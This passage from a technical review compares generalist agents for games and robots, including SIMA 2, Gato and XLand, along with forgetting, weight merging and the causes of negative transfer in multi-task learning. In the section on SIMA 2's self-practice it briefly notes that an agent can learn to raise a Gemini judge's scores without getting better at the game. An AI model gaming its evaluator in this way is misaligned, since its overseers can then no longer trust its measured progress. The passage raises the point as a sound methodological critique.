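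SIMA 2's results varied more by skill. It was almost as good as people at interacting with characters and machines and at finding and moving objects, but it lagged in gathering resources and in combat. Hunting a deer in *Valheim*, for instance, usually means crouching, approaching from downwind and striking quickly. If the deer runs, the player has to chase it and make decisions in a fraction of a second. People also did much better at combat when they had no time limit, so some of the difficulty comes from the tasks themselves.

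The doubling from SIMA to SIMA 2 doesn't show whether training on many games beats training on one. SIMA 2 has a different base model, new kinds of data and a stage of reinforcement learning, and the team trained no single-game version for comparison. SIMA 2's ten training environments also include *Hydroneer*, *Wobbly Life* and *Space Engineers*. SIMA's main agent in 2024 had trained on none of these three. If the team reused that agent without further training, part of SIMA 2's lead comes from testing SIMA on unfamiliar games.

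### Two games that neither agent had trained on

The SIMA Team tested transfer on ASKA, a Viking survival game, and on 50 types of task from MineDojo, a set of tests built on *Minecraft*. Neither SIMA nor SIMA 2 had trained on these games. SIMA succeeded on two of the MineDojo task types, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 succeeded on 26, including harvesting coal and fighting zombies and skeletons. In ASKA, SIMA could do little more than open the map or pick up an object next to it, while SIMA 2 could find a campfire and use unfamiliar menus. The team reports that SIMA 2 led by over 10% in each game, presumably in percentage points.

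For a human comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or MineDojo, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic rules. Only their first attempts counted, because people learn a new game within two or three tasks. The players succeeded on about 32% of attempts across 25 tasks in ASKA and 19% across 16 tasks in MineDojo.

That 19% and SIMA 2's 26 out of 50 do not show that the agent did better than people, because the 26 is a count of task types, each of which the team ran from 15 different starting points. If SIMA 2 had succeeded from five of the 15 on each of those 26 types and failed everywhere else, its success rate would be 17%. The team describes SIMA 2 as approaching the level of a first-time human player and warns against reading much into direct comparisons. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, and the agents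 because they explored badly.

Practice in other games probably helped SIMA 2 here, since ASKA also involves gathering, crafting and fighting. The SIMA Team gives the example of an agent applying what it learned about mining in one game to harvesting in another. But SIMA 2 could also use Gemini's existing knowledge. The internet is full of material about *Minecraft*, and the team chose MineDojo partly to see how much SIMA 2 could draw on what Gemini already knew. ASKA is a better test in this respect because it came out only in June 2024, although a model that already knows what a campfire looks like has an advantage in any game. To measure what the other games contributed, the team could train one Gemini model on a single game and another on all ten, then test both in ASKA.

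SIMA 2 can also improve at a new game by practising on its own, so its first attempts don't show the limit of what it can learn.

### Outside assessments and rival agents

NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* reports that Julian Togelius, a New York University professor, called SIMA 2 an interesting result. He said that earlier attempts to train one system to play multiple games had not succeeded, and that playing in real time from images alone is "hard mode". He was open to the idea that such agents could lead to better robots, but said the real world is both harder and easier than video games.

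His remark about earlier attempts is too sweeping if it includes Atari. Google Research's *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers* says Lee and colleagues' Atari network had a combined score comparable to that of 41 single-game specialists. But Atari games have simple graphics and few controls, while SIMA 2 has to handle detailed 3D scenes and use a full keyboard and mouse.

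*One Agent, Many Environments* took SIMA's results as evidence that an agent trained on several games can outperform one trained on a single game. That is a fair reading of the scores, but the article doesn't discuss how much more data the multi-game agent had.

The SIMA Team lists two rival agents for 3D games from 2025, ByteDance's Lumine and Game-TARS, among recent attempts at a generalist, but it compares SIMA 2 only with SIMA, human players and unmodified Gemini models. Unlike the 2024 SIMA paper, neither that evaluation nor the one published for NitroGen compares a generalist with a well-trained specialist in each game.

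SIMA 2 was still the agent that DeepMind presented in August 2026. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) gives no new scores for it but announces research in *EVE Online*, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one changing universe for more than twenty years. The work will begin in an offline copy of the game. One aim is an agent that can learn new skills without forgetting old ones. SIMA's comparisons can't test for that, because SIMA learned all its games together, while an agent in *EVE Online* would have to keep learning after its initial training.

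## What does it cost to add new tasks to a trained network?

The usual way to add a task to a trained network is fine-tuning, which means training it further on new play or demonstrations of that task. Fine-tuning changes weights that the old tasks rely on, so the network may get worse at them. DeepMind's teams ran separate experiments to measure how much new data fine-tuning needs and how much performance on old tasks drops.

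### Half an hour of practice in XLand

Stooke and colleagues trained the finished XLand agent on a single new task for another 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes. This could greatly raise its score on that task. Agents trained from scratch for the same length of time often failed completely.

Half an hour was enough because the simulator runs far faster than real time. The 100 million steps come to about 111,000 episodes, or 154 days of continuous play in game time. That is 0.05% of the agent's original 200 billion steps, but far more practice than a person would need to learn an XLand game.

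Fine-tuning also takes few steps only because the network has already been trained. A team that wanted an agent for one XLand task would have to count the original 200 billion steps as well as the fine-tuning. But each further task adds only 0.05% of the original number, so the team could fine-tune for 2,000 tasks before the extra steps matched the original training.

The earlier training probably helped mainly by getting the agent to its first reward, which a new network may never reach on a hard task. The trained agent already scored on most tasks, so fine-tuning had successes to build on. If so, fine-tuning should help much less on tasks where the trained agent also scored nothing, such as the one with the wide gap.

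### Gato and four unfamiliar tasks

A prompt was not enough to teach Gato a new task, partly because a typical Atari recording is about 20 times as long as Gato's maximum input. Reed and colleagues fine-tuned the network on demonstrations instead.

The Gato team removed four tasks from the training data and compared four networks of 364 million parameters. One trained on all the remaining data, one only on tasks from the same domain as the removed task, and one only on text and images with text. The fourth started from random weights.

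The team then fine-tuned each network on 1, 3, 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 demonstrations of the new task. They drew these from an expert's 2,000 best episodes and repeated the draw three times to reduce the effect of chance. Each run made 10,000 updates on a total of about 655 million tokens, or about 0.125% of the tokens in the original training. The team tested the network every 100 updates and reported its best average score over 50 episodes.

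| New task | Best starting point | Effect of earlier training on text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart (Control Suite) | Everything, then the same domain | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated arm (Meta-World) | Everything, slightly ahead of the same domain | Worse than random weights |
| Collecting apples in the right order (DM Lab) | The same domain, with no visible gain from adding the rest | Some benefit |
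| *Boxing* (Atari) | Random weights | No benefit |

Broad earlier training reduced the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given score on the pole and arm tasks. In the apple task, experience of other DM Lab levels was enough to bring the network close to the maximum reward. The team thinks text and image data helped there because DM Lab's simulated scenes look fairly natural, so skills from captioning photographs could carry over. Text and image data did not help with one of the other two tasks and lowered performance on the other, and neither task needed image processing.

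In *Boxing*, no kind of earlier training helped, and the network with random weights seemed to do best. The team's explanation is that the game looks very different from the rest of the data. That would include the other Atari games, since the network trained on those did no better. Atari games share a screen format and a small set of buttons, but each has its own pictures and rules. A trained network can therefore need as much experience as an untrained one to learn a new task, even one from a familiar family.

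### New blocks and a new goal for a robot arm

Gato's robot task is to stack a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one. The team fine-tuned the full-sized Gato on demonstrations with five sets of blocks whose shapes were new to it. After ten 20-second episodes, it matched the agent that had supplied the demonstrations. Gato did best with 100 or 1,000 episodes, beating that agent, and slightly worse with 5,000.

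Larger networks needed fewer demonstrations. In simulation, the 79-million-parameter network did clearly worse than the two larger ones. The 364-million-parameter network overfitted and got worse when fine-tuned on a single episode, which a run of 10,000 updates would go through about 10,000 times.

However, more varied earlier training didn't always reduce the number of demonstrations a new task needed, and in another simulated stacking test it made the task harder to learn. Reed and colleagues compared 364-million-parameter networks with different training histories. The one trained only on block stacking did best overall. A network trained only on the Control Suite's simulated bodies beat the one trained on everything, both before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on a lot of data. They suggest that Gato may not use what it learned from text when it adapts to robot tasks.

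The team also changed the goal and kept nearly everything else the same. The arm had to stack the blue block on the green one, whereas all of the roughly 400,000 robot episodes in Gato's training showed red on blue. People recorded 500 demonstrations by steering the arm with a 3D mouse, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. The team added simulated demonstrations of the new goal, which made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. Gato then succeeded in 60% of its attempts on the real robot. A network that learned the new goal from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. This second network usually moved towards the blue block and occasionally put it on the green one, but almost never made a stable stack.

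Of all Gato's fine-tuning tests, this one comes closest to measuring what it takes to add a goal alone. It took under three hours of human work, plus the simulated data, because Gato had already learned to see, reach and grip. Some of that work and data was needed because Gato has no goal input. An XLand agent receives its goal as an input, so it can attempt a new combination of conditions without any new training.

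Reed and colleagues report the fine-tuned network's success only on the new goal. They could have measured any loss on the earlier goal by testing the same network on stacking red on blue again.

### SIMA 2 practises on its own

Gato needed people to demonstrate its new goal. The SIMA Team tested whether SIMA 2 could learn a new game without demonstrations, using Gemini to set the tasks and judge the attempts.

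One Gemini model proposes a task that the agent could probably achieve from the current state of the game. SIMA 2 attempts it. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, using written criteria that cover whether the agent finished the task and whether it did anything unnecessary. A score of 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts and tries again. The team adjusted the wording of the criteria until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of recordings, but used only a small set of recordings to do so.

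The team first tried this in ASKA, which SIMA 2 had not trained on, with a fixed list of tasks such as "Pick up the sticks" and "Extinguish the campfire". At the start, SIMA 2 succeeded on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours or more. It had also learned to find unfamiliar objects, such as a rain collector.

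These scores may overstate the improvement, because the team used the same judge's scores to train the agent and to measure its progress. An agent can learn to get higher scores from a judge without getting better at the game. Comparing the agent with people doesn't remove this problem, because the people hadn't trained on that judge's scores.

In another test in ASKA, the team let Gemini choose the tasks and told it to concentrate on skills that help a player progress, such as gathering and crafting. SIMA 2 had struggled with the game's crafting menu, which is unlike those in its training games, but it learned to use the menu through this practice. A person then gave the agent instructions from the start of a new game, and it built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than it had without the practice. A shelter either exists in the game or doesn't, so this result depends less on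 the judge and is more convincing than the scores.

The agent needed no human demonstrations to learn ASKA, but training took computation to run the game, the agent and the two other Gemini models. The team reports progress in rounds of training, not hours of play, so we can't compare the amount of experience with the 154 days of play in XLand.

The team ran a similar experiment in Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates worlds a player can move through. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores rose on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. The team also tested it in natural scenes where it hadn't practised, on tasks such as going to a red mushroom, and it improved on most but not all of them. Practice on one set of tasks therefore reduced the experience that most of the others would need.

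### What the game training did to SIMA 2's reasoning

The SIMA Team also tested Gemini models without the gameplay training on its automatically scored tasks in the ten training environments. Flash-Lite, the model SIMA 2 starts from, succeeded on 3.2% of the tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. The team had put considerable effort into prompting the models to produce actions in the right format. The larger model's greater general knowledge therefore did not make up for its lack of gameplay training.

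The team gave SIMA 2 three reasoning tests to see what it had lost in exchange for its game skills. LiveCodeBench requires writing working computer programs, AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA Diamond has hard science questions. The table shows the change in SIMA 2's score relative to the untuned Gemini model. The last row is the plain average of the three changes.

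| Test | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |
| Average | −15.3% | −14.4% |

The SIMA Team calls these losses a minor regression and says reinforcement learning caused no significant further loss. "Minor" fairly describes the loss in coding after supervised training, but it is hard to apply to mathematics, where the model lost a quarter of its score, or to science, where it lost a sixth and then a little more after reinforcement learning.

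The percentages are relative to the untuned model's scores, and they understate the loss in science. GPQA questions offer four answers, so guessing scores 25%. If the untuned model scored 60%, a relative loss of 19.5% would bring it to about 48%. Its lead over guessing would fall from 35 points to 23, a loss of about a third. The team doesn't publish the untuned model's scores, so the actual share could be higher or lower.

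The claim about reinforcement learning holds for the average, which hardly changed. However, the loss in coding doubled, the loss in science grew, and the mathematics score partly recovered. That recovery may be chance, because each AIME exam has only 15 questions. If the team used 30 questions and the untuned model solved 20, the trained model would have solved about 15 after the supervised stage and 17 after reinforcement learning, and a difference of two questions is too small to show a recovery.

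The final average loss works out to about 1.4% of the reasoning score for each of the ten environments. This average is a poor guide to the loss from an eleventh game, because the first few games, in which SIMA 2 had to learn to control a character with a keyboard and mouse, may have caused most of the total.

### Too little room, or old skills overwritten?

Two things could have caused SIMA 2's losses. One is a lack of capacity, meaning that no setting of the weights in a network of that size could play the games as well as SIMA 2 does and reason as well as Gemini did. The other is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites weights that the old skills need, even though the network has room for both old and new skills. If the cause is a lack of capacity, each new goal uses up some of a limited supply, whereas if it is forgetting, better training could avoid the loss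 without adding parameters.

We can't tell which it was from the SIMA Team's results, because the team tuned one size of model on one mixture of data. Three further experiments would help:

- Give a larger Gemini model the same game training. If it lost just as much, lack of capacity would be an unlikely cause. A smaller loss would fit both explanations, because a larger network may also need to change each weight less to learn the same games.
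- Fine-tune a copy of Flash-Lite for equally long on other data that contains no games and no reasoning problems. If its mathematics score also fell by a quarter, the loss would come from any long spell of training on something else, and not from having to hold the games.
- Change the proportions of game data and ordinary data. A mixture that produced the same game skill with a smaller loss of reasoning would show that the network had room for more than SIMA 2 retained.

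The SIMA Team describes game skill and reasoning as competing aims, with a frontier of best possible combinations. It has measured only one tuned model, whose combination of the two may fall well short of that frontier.

### Robot models that lost their language

Other models lost far more of their earlier abilities than SIMA 2 did when they learned to act. A vision-language model takes in images and text and outputs text. Robotics researchers often fine-tune one on recordings of robots until it outputs movements, and call the result a vision-language-action model. SIMA 2 is a model of this kind for games.

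*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much OpenVLA and ECoT, two robot models built from the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, kept of that model's abilities. On 12 tests that ask questions about images, OpenVLA scored zero on ten. On questions about writing in photographs, for example, it scored 0, compared with 42.5 for the original model. Its 26.3 on a test of college-level questions is close to what guessing among four answers would give. ECoT did about as badly.

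Robot training doesn't always destroy what a model could do before. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) claims this in its title for models that learn new tasks one after another. The old tasks are presumably other robot tasks, with the same kind of input and output as the new ones. Going from answering questions to moving an arm is a much bigger change, so the two results can both be right.

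### Ways to keep the old abilities

The table shows scores before and after several models learned to act. The tests differ from row to row, so the scores are mainly useful for comparison within a row. TextVQA contains questions about writing in photographs, and VQAv2 contains general questions about photographs.

| Remedy | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | OpenVLA | TextVQA | 42.5 | 0 |
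| Mixing in old data | SIMA 2 | Average of the three reasoning tests | 100 | 86 |
| Mixing in old data | π0.5 | VQAv2 | 53.8 | 8.2 |
| Small corrections to the weights, actions written as language | VLM2VLA | TextVQA | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| Small corrections to the weights, actions written as special tokens | VLM2VLA-AT | TextVQA | 68.9 | 64.2 |
| Merging the old and new weights | π0.5, merged | VQAv2 | 53.8 | 48.7 |

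**Mixing in old data.** During robot training, developers can keep training the model on some of the text and images it learned from before. The SIMA Team did this while training SIMA 2 on gameplay and says the mixture was crucial for keeping the model's original abilities. It doesn't report a version trained on gameplay alone, so we don't know how much of the remaining 86% is due to the mixture.

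Training on a mixture isn't a reliable remedy. π0.5, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, was trained this way and still kept only about 15% of its original VQAv2 score. In Hancock and colleagues' tests, MolmoAct, also trained on a mixture, scored 57.5 on TextVQA but only 2.0 on questions about diagrams. Hancock and colleagues point out that finding the right proportions takes many expensive training runs, each of which has to be tested on both robot skill and language.

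**Writing actions as language.** Many robot models represent movements with tokens that the original model almost never used, so the robot data looks nothing like the text it learned from. Hancock and colleagues instead described the movements in ordinary words and numbers, such as an instruction to move forward a given number of centimetres. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google vision-language model with 12 billion parameters, on this text using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to each weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so training adjusts far fewer numbers. Adding the corrections to the original weights afterwards leaves the network the same size.

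The resulting model, VLM2VLA, kept at least 85% of Gemma's score on each of the 12 tests, and about 96% on average. LoRA seems to explain most of this, because a copy that also used LoRA but learned its actions as special tokens still kept about 91%.

Writing actions as language made more difference when the robot needed knowledge from outside its robot data. In one test, the arm had to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who never appears in that data. VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of 30 attempts, and the copy that used special tokens for actions succeeded in 30%. OpenVLA did best on the simplest tasks, though it had trained on a much larger collection of robot recordings.

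VLM2VLA's way of keeping its language ability has drawbacks. It typically takes about six seconds to generate a group of movements, because it writes out a plan and then the numbers. It also controls only the gripper's position, not its rotation. It therefore had less to learn than a model that controls the whole arm, which may have helped it keep its language ability.

**Protecting the pretrained network.** Some robot models add a separate module that produces the movements. In ordinary training, the corrections computed from the module's errors, called gradients, also change the pretrained network's weights. Developers can block these gradients so that only the module learns from the robot's actions. Hancock and colleagues describe this method but give no figure for how much of the pretrained network's ability it preserves.

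A stricter version freezes all the pretrained network's weights, so it can still answer every question as well as before. The new task then requires extra parameters in the module. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) write in *Bring Back Language to Actions* that a frozen network can't fully adapt what it has learned about images to the needs of a robot.

### Recovering a lost ability without a larger network

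Aissi and colleagues also tried to restore lost abilities after the robot training ended. Their test gives better evidence on capacity than SIMA 2's, because their method adds no weights to the network.

They started with PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and with π0.5, which Physical Intelligence built from it. For each layer, they subtracted PaliGemma's weights from π0.5's. The difference is the change that robot training made. They split it into many separate components and gave each one a coefficient between 0 and 1:

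W_merged = W_old + Σ_k α_k C_k

where W_old is the layer's weights in PaliGemma, C_k is component k of the change, and α_k is its coefficient. If every coefficient is 0, the result is PaliGemma, and if every coefficient is 1, it is π0.5. An optimiser then chose about 380,000 coefficients so that the merged network would describe images as PaliGemma does and move the robot as π0.5 does.

The merged network scored 48.7 on VQAv2, recovering 89% of what π0.5 had lost. Its average success on three sets of simulated robot tasks was 90%, compared with 91% for π0.5. It recovered less on questions about scenes with robots, where its scores were 60 to 80% of PaliGemma's. Even so, one set of weights of the original size could do most of both jobs, so most of the loss on VQAv2 came from how the model was trained, not from a lack of capacity.

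Part of the merged network's skill at moving the robot arm sits in parameters that PaliGemma never had, because Aissi and colleagues copied over π0.5's separate action module unchanged. They tested only models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, on robot tasks mainly from one simulated benchmark. We can't assume that SIMA 2's lost mathematical ability would come back as easily as PaliGemma's ability to answer questions about photographs.

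The robot skill was also spread widely through the weights. When Aissi and colleagues kept only the 16 largest components of the change in each layer, the robot never succeeded. With 256 it succeeded 64% of the time, and it took 1,024 to pass 90%. These results don't mean that the skill needs so many components, because ordinary fine-tuning puts no pressure on the network to keep the change compact. VLM2VLA learned to control a robot through much smaller corrections, although its movements were simpler.

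The method worked less well on π0-FAST, a model that produces its movements through the same output layer as its words. Merging recovered only 43% of what the model had lost on VQAv2, and its average success rate on robot tasks fell from 80% to 71%. This may be because actions and language compete for capacity when they share an output layer. But merging can only blend two existing sets of weights, so a different training method might still find weights that handle both well.

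## When more tasks lower the scores, is the network too small or is the training at fault?

Aissi and colleagues added no weights to π0.5 but recovered most of what it had lost, so a network can lose a skill that it has room for. If a network learns all its tasks together and its average score falls as the number of tasks grows, the network may be too small, or the training may have missed better weights. Several faults in training can cause such a fall, and a larger network fixes only some of them.

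### Five causes of negative transfer

Many reinforcement learning methods train two networks together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to correct the actor, and the agent doesn't need the critic afterwards.

Unequal reward scales distort the critic's training. The critic's usual loss is the squared difference between its estimate and the reward that followed, so larger errors produce larger corrections to the weights. In the Atari game *Boxing* a very good score is close to 100, while Lee and colleagues' agent scored 3.1 million in *Atlantis*. If a critic learned both games from raw scores, the corrections from *Atlantis* would be far larger, and the shared weights would be fitted mostly to that game. The XLand agents largely avoided this problem because every game gives a reward of 0 or 1 at each step.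 Gato and the first SIMA avoided it because they learned by imitation, which uses no rewards.

Gradients can conflict even when the rewards are equal. A task's gradient shows how to change each weight to improve that task, and two tasks may need opposite changes to the same weight. Suppose a network has two weights and two goals, holding the purple sphere and standing on the orange floor. The gradient is (3, 1) for the sphere goal and (−2, 2) for the floor goal. A small step changes performance on each goal by roughly the dot product of the step and that goal's gradient.

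| Step taken | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Benefit to the sphere goal | Benefit to the floor goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere's change alone | 3 | 1 | 10 | −4 |
| Floor's change alone | −2 | 2 | −4 | 8 |
| Sum of the two | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Sum, if the floor's rewards were ten times larger | −17 | 21 | −30 | 76 |

When the rewards are equal, the agent still improves at both goals, but more slowly than it would at either one alone. When they are unequal, the training step makes the agent worse at holding the sphere. Conflict is unavoidable if the network's input doesn't identify the task, because the same input then has to produce two different actions.

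More tasks can also mean less data for each. An agent that plays for 100 million steps gets 10 million steps per task if it has ten tasks and 2 million if it has fifty. Unless practice on one task helps with the others, the agent with fifty tasks will play each one worse, however large its network.

A network can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One sign is dormant neurons, units whose output stays close to zero for almost any input. They contribute almost nothing and training hardly changes them, so part of the network goes unused while tasks remain to be learned.

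The last cause is a true lack of capacity, which no change in the training can cure.

### Two early fixes that left the network's size alone

DeepMind's PopArt, published in 2018, deals with unequal rewards. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns in each game, and the critic learns to predict the normalised return. The estimate in the game's own units is

v = σ (w·h + b) + μ

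where h is the output of the shared layers, and w and b belong to the game's own final layer. Whenever μ and σ change to μ′ and σ′, the program also sets w′ = σw/σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′. Substituting these into the formula gives the same v as before, so updating the scale doesn't disturb what the critic has learned. A game that pays in millions then produces corrections of about the same size as a game that pays in tens.

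Gradient surgery, from 2020, deals with conflict. If two tasks' changes g₁ and g₂ have a negative dot product, the program removes from each the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

In the example with unequal rewards, the sphere's change goes from (3, 1) to (2, 2) and the floor's from (−20, 20) to (−8, 24), so their sum goes from (−17, 21) to (−6, 26). The benefit to the sphere goal rises from −30 to 8, while the benefit to the floor goal falls only slightly, from 76 to 64.

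Both methods assume that the network could perform better than it does after ordinary training. Neither adds capacity to the shared layers, so any gain they produce on the same tasks and data comes from better training.

### Experiments that can separate the causes

A researcher can keep the network fixed and add tasks to see whether scores fall, but any of the five causes can produce a fall. The new tasks may also be harder, so the researcher has to score the original tasks separately.

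Enlarging the network while keeping the tasks fixed tests whether more parameters help. It doesn't show whether they help by adding capacity, speeding up learning or reducing conflicts between tasks. Gato's size experiment and AdA's scaling laws have the same limitation.

Holding the data per task constant removes one explanation. If ten tasks get 20 million steps in total, fifty tasks should get 100 million.

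The most informative experiment changes only the training and keeps the network and tasks the same. If scores rise, the network was already large enough for at least the higher scores. If they don't, a better training method might still have raised them, so it is much easier to show that a network was large enough than that it was too small.

| Cause | What should help at the same network size | What a larger network should do |
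|---|---|---|
| Unequal reward scales | Rescaling the rewards or the critic's targets | Little by itself |
| Conflicting gradients | Combining the changes differently, or identifying the task more clearly | Make conflicts rarer |
| Too little data per task | More data | Help, if it learns more from each example |
| Lost ability to learn | More varied tasks, or a new network with a teacher | Help or harm |
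| Lack of capacity | Nothing | Raise scores until it is large enough |

### One robot policy for 10 to 80 assembly tasks

The steepest fall is in robotic assembly. Tang, Akinola and colleagues (*AutoMate*, 2024) trained a simulated arm to insert a plug into a matching socket, with about a millimetre to spare across the plug's width. They trained a specialist for each of 100 pairs of parts, which they call assemblies. The specialists succeeded 81.5% of the time on average.

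The team then trained generalist policies on 10, 20 and up to 80 assemblies, and tested each policy 5,000 times on every assembly it had learned. The table gives the approximate success rates, and its third column gives the expected number of successes if the robot tries each assembly once. The last column shows what the success rate would be if the network had a fixed total of 16 successes spread over its assemblies.

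| Assemblies | Success rate | Expected successes | Success rate under a fixed budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 8 | About 80%, the specialists' level |
| 20 | 80% | 16 | 80% |
| 30 | 55% | 16.5 | 53% |
| 40 | 30% | 12 | 40% |
| 50 | 20% | 10 | 32% |
| 60 | 20% | 12 | 27% |
| 70 | 20% | 14 | 23% |
| 80 | 20% | 16 | 20% |

A fixed capacity fits the results well at 20, 30 and 80 assemblies but not in between. With 50 assemblies, the policy managed only about 10 successes. The success rates are rounded, but even 25% would give only 12.5. If the assemblies in each set were about equally hard, a network with room for 16 successes could have reached 16 by learning 20 of the 50 and ignoring the rest, so the policy did worse than its network allowed.

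The policy's network is very small, with a recurrent layer of 256 units and four further layers of 512, 256, 128 and 64 units. Judging by these sizes and the length of its input, it has roughly 500,000 to 700,000 weights, less than a hundredth as many as the smallest Gato. That is around 30,000 weights per assembly at 20 assemblies and 7,500 at 80. The network is therefore quite plausibly too small for the larger counts, and training one ten times the size on 40 assemblies would be a simple test.

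The generalist may also receive too little information about the parts. A specialist always handles the same plug, so it needs no description of it. The generalist receives a code of 32 numbers for the plug and another 32 for the socket. A separate network, trained on 1,000 parts, produces each code by compressing 2,000 points on the part's surface so that it can approximately rebuild them from the code. This network minimizes the average error over all the points, so a code can miss a narrow ridge that determines whether the plug goes in. With more assemblies, more pairs are likely to have nearly the same code but need different movements. Tang and colleagues expect a code with more information about the surface to raise the generalist's success rate.

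The clearest evidence of a training fault comes from the 20 assemblies on which the policy did well. The team trained the generalist there in several ways:

| Training of the generalist on 20 assemblies | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitating recordings of the specialists | 28.8% |
| The same, then asking the specialists to correct it in situations it reached itself | 31.1% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 52.9% |
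| The same, with reinforcement learning that gradually removes the easiest starting positions | 80.4% |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch, also removing the easiest starts | 48.4% |

The full method raised success by more than 50 percentage points over plain imitation. From the imitation result alone, a researcher might have concluded that the network could hold only about six assemblies (20 × 0.29), when it could hold at least 16.

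The 30% at 40 assemblies is close to what imitation alone achieved at 20, so the later stages of training may have stopped working as the number of assemblies grew. In the correction stage, the team ran the generalist for 256 episodes. If that was the total and not the number per assembly, each assembly got about 13 episodes with 20 assemblies but only about 3 with 80.

When 20 assemblies shared one network, the success rate fell very little. On a real robot, the generalist succeeded in 84.5% of 200 attempts, and the specialists in 86.5%.

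### Ten tasks and fifty tasks with equal practice

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) found a milder fall with equal practice per task. The team trained agents on 10 and 50 of Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, with two million steps per task, and repeated each experiment with ten different sets of random starting weights.

They first rebuilt four network designs made for learning many tasks. One design, PaCo, mixes a shared set of weights in proportions it learns for each task. It scored 73.6% with 10 tasks and 58.9% with 50. Another, MOORE, combines several expert modules and fell from 83.2% to 72.0%. Less data per task can't explain these falls. But the larger set also includes tasks the agents never learned to solve, so the averages don't show whether performance on any of the original tasks fell.

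The expected number of successes still rose about fourfold, from 7.4 to 29 for PaCo and from 8.3 to 36 for MOORE. Tang and colleagues' policy, by contrast, had a nearly fixed number of successes beyond 20 assemblies.

The team then widened a plain network with three hidden layers until it had as many parameters as each special design. The plain network did as well as the special designs or better, and widening it further raised scores again, with diminishing returns. Much of the apparent benefit of the special designs had therefore come from their extra parameters, which suggests that network size was one of the limits on these scores.

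To find out where the extra parameters helped, the team started with 1,024 units per layer in both the actor and the critic, then shrank each separately and trained on the ten tasks. When they cut only the actor, to 400 and then 200 units, the agent did about as well as before. When they cut only the critic, performance dropped substantially. They suggest that the critic needs more capacity because it has to estimate values for many different tasks.

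The actor is the part that carries out the tasks after training. At 200 units per layer, it has about 2 × 200² = 80,000 weights between its hidden layers, compared with 2.1 million at 1,024 units. Those 80,000 weights were enough for ten tasks, or about 8,000 per task, as long as training also used a much larger critic. (The actor also has a small output layer for each task, so its total size grows with the number of tasks.) Needing a large network for training therefore doesn't mean the finished behaviour needs that many weights. But the team made this comparison only on the ten-task set, whose tasks have a lot in common.

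The team also counted dormant neurons. With 10 tasks, the share of dormant neurons rose with network size, peaking in the widest network, which had 4,096 units per layer. With 50 tasks, almost no neurons were dormant at any size. Results from 25 tasks also supported the conclusion that large networks stay more active when they have more to learn. The team's explanation is that a few tasks need only part of a large network, while many tasks keep all of it in use. Scores on the ten tasks still rose with size, so the dormant neurons were a warning sign but had not yet done visible harm. In this experiment, adding tasks reduced one of the faults that can cause negative transfer.

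McLean and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which methods like gradient surgery did not significantly outperform simple networks trained with good regularisation, which keeps the weights or outputs from becoming extreme.

### Large critics

*TD-MPC2* (2023) describes an early example of one agent that learned many control tasks with a large network. The agent plans with a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. Its multi-task version learned from recordings of 80 simulated robot tasks with 12 different bodies, with six million steps of expert play for each task. The agent did not have to find rewards for itself, so the experiment avoided much of the difficulty of learning many tasks by trial and error.

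Two years later, *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* trained agents on many tasks by trial and error, without expert recordings. Its method, BRC, has three parts, and each relates to a different cause of negative transfer.

- BRC divides each task's rewards by the highest return the agent has achieved on it so far, which puts the tasks on a similar scale. The critic then sorts the possible values into bins and predicts a probability for each. The correction to a bin's score is the difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1, however large the reward.
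- Each task has an embedding, a list of numbers that tells the network which task it is playing. Training adjusts these numbers along with the weights, and similar robots end up with similar lists.
- The critic is much larger than usual, and its layers include normalisation and shortcuts that keep training stable.

The team trained agents with every combination of the three parts on nine tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. Averaged over every order of adding the parts, the larger critic accounted for 62% of the improvement. But a critic of the ordinary design got worse as it grew, with many tasks as well as with one. If the critic's small size had been the only problem, the extra parameters should have helped.

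Conflicts between gradients became rarer as the BRC networks grew. One likely reason is that unrelated directions in a space with very many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so a change that helps one task has little effect on another. The team concludes that methods like gradient surgery may be unnecessary in networks above a certain size.

How the network is told which task it faces also mattered. A common alternative to embeddings is to give each task its own output layer, or head. Small networks with separate heads did worse than single-task agents, while large ones did better. Networks with embeddings did better than single-task agents at every size tested. Switching to embeddings removed the negative transfer in small networks, which someone who tested only separate heads would probably have blamed on network size.

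### Measuring the original tasks again

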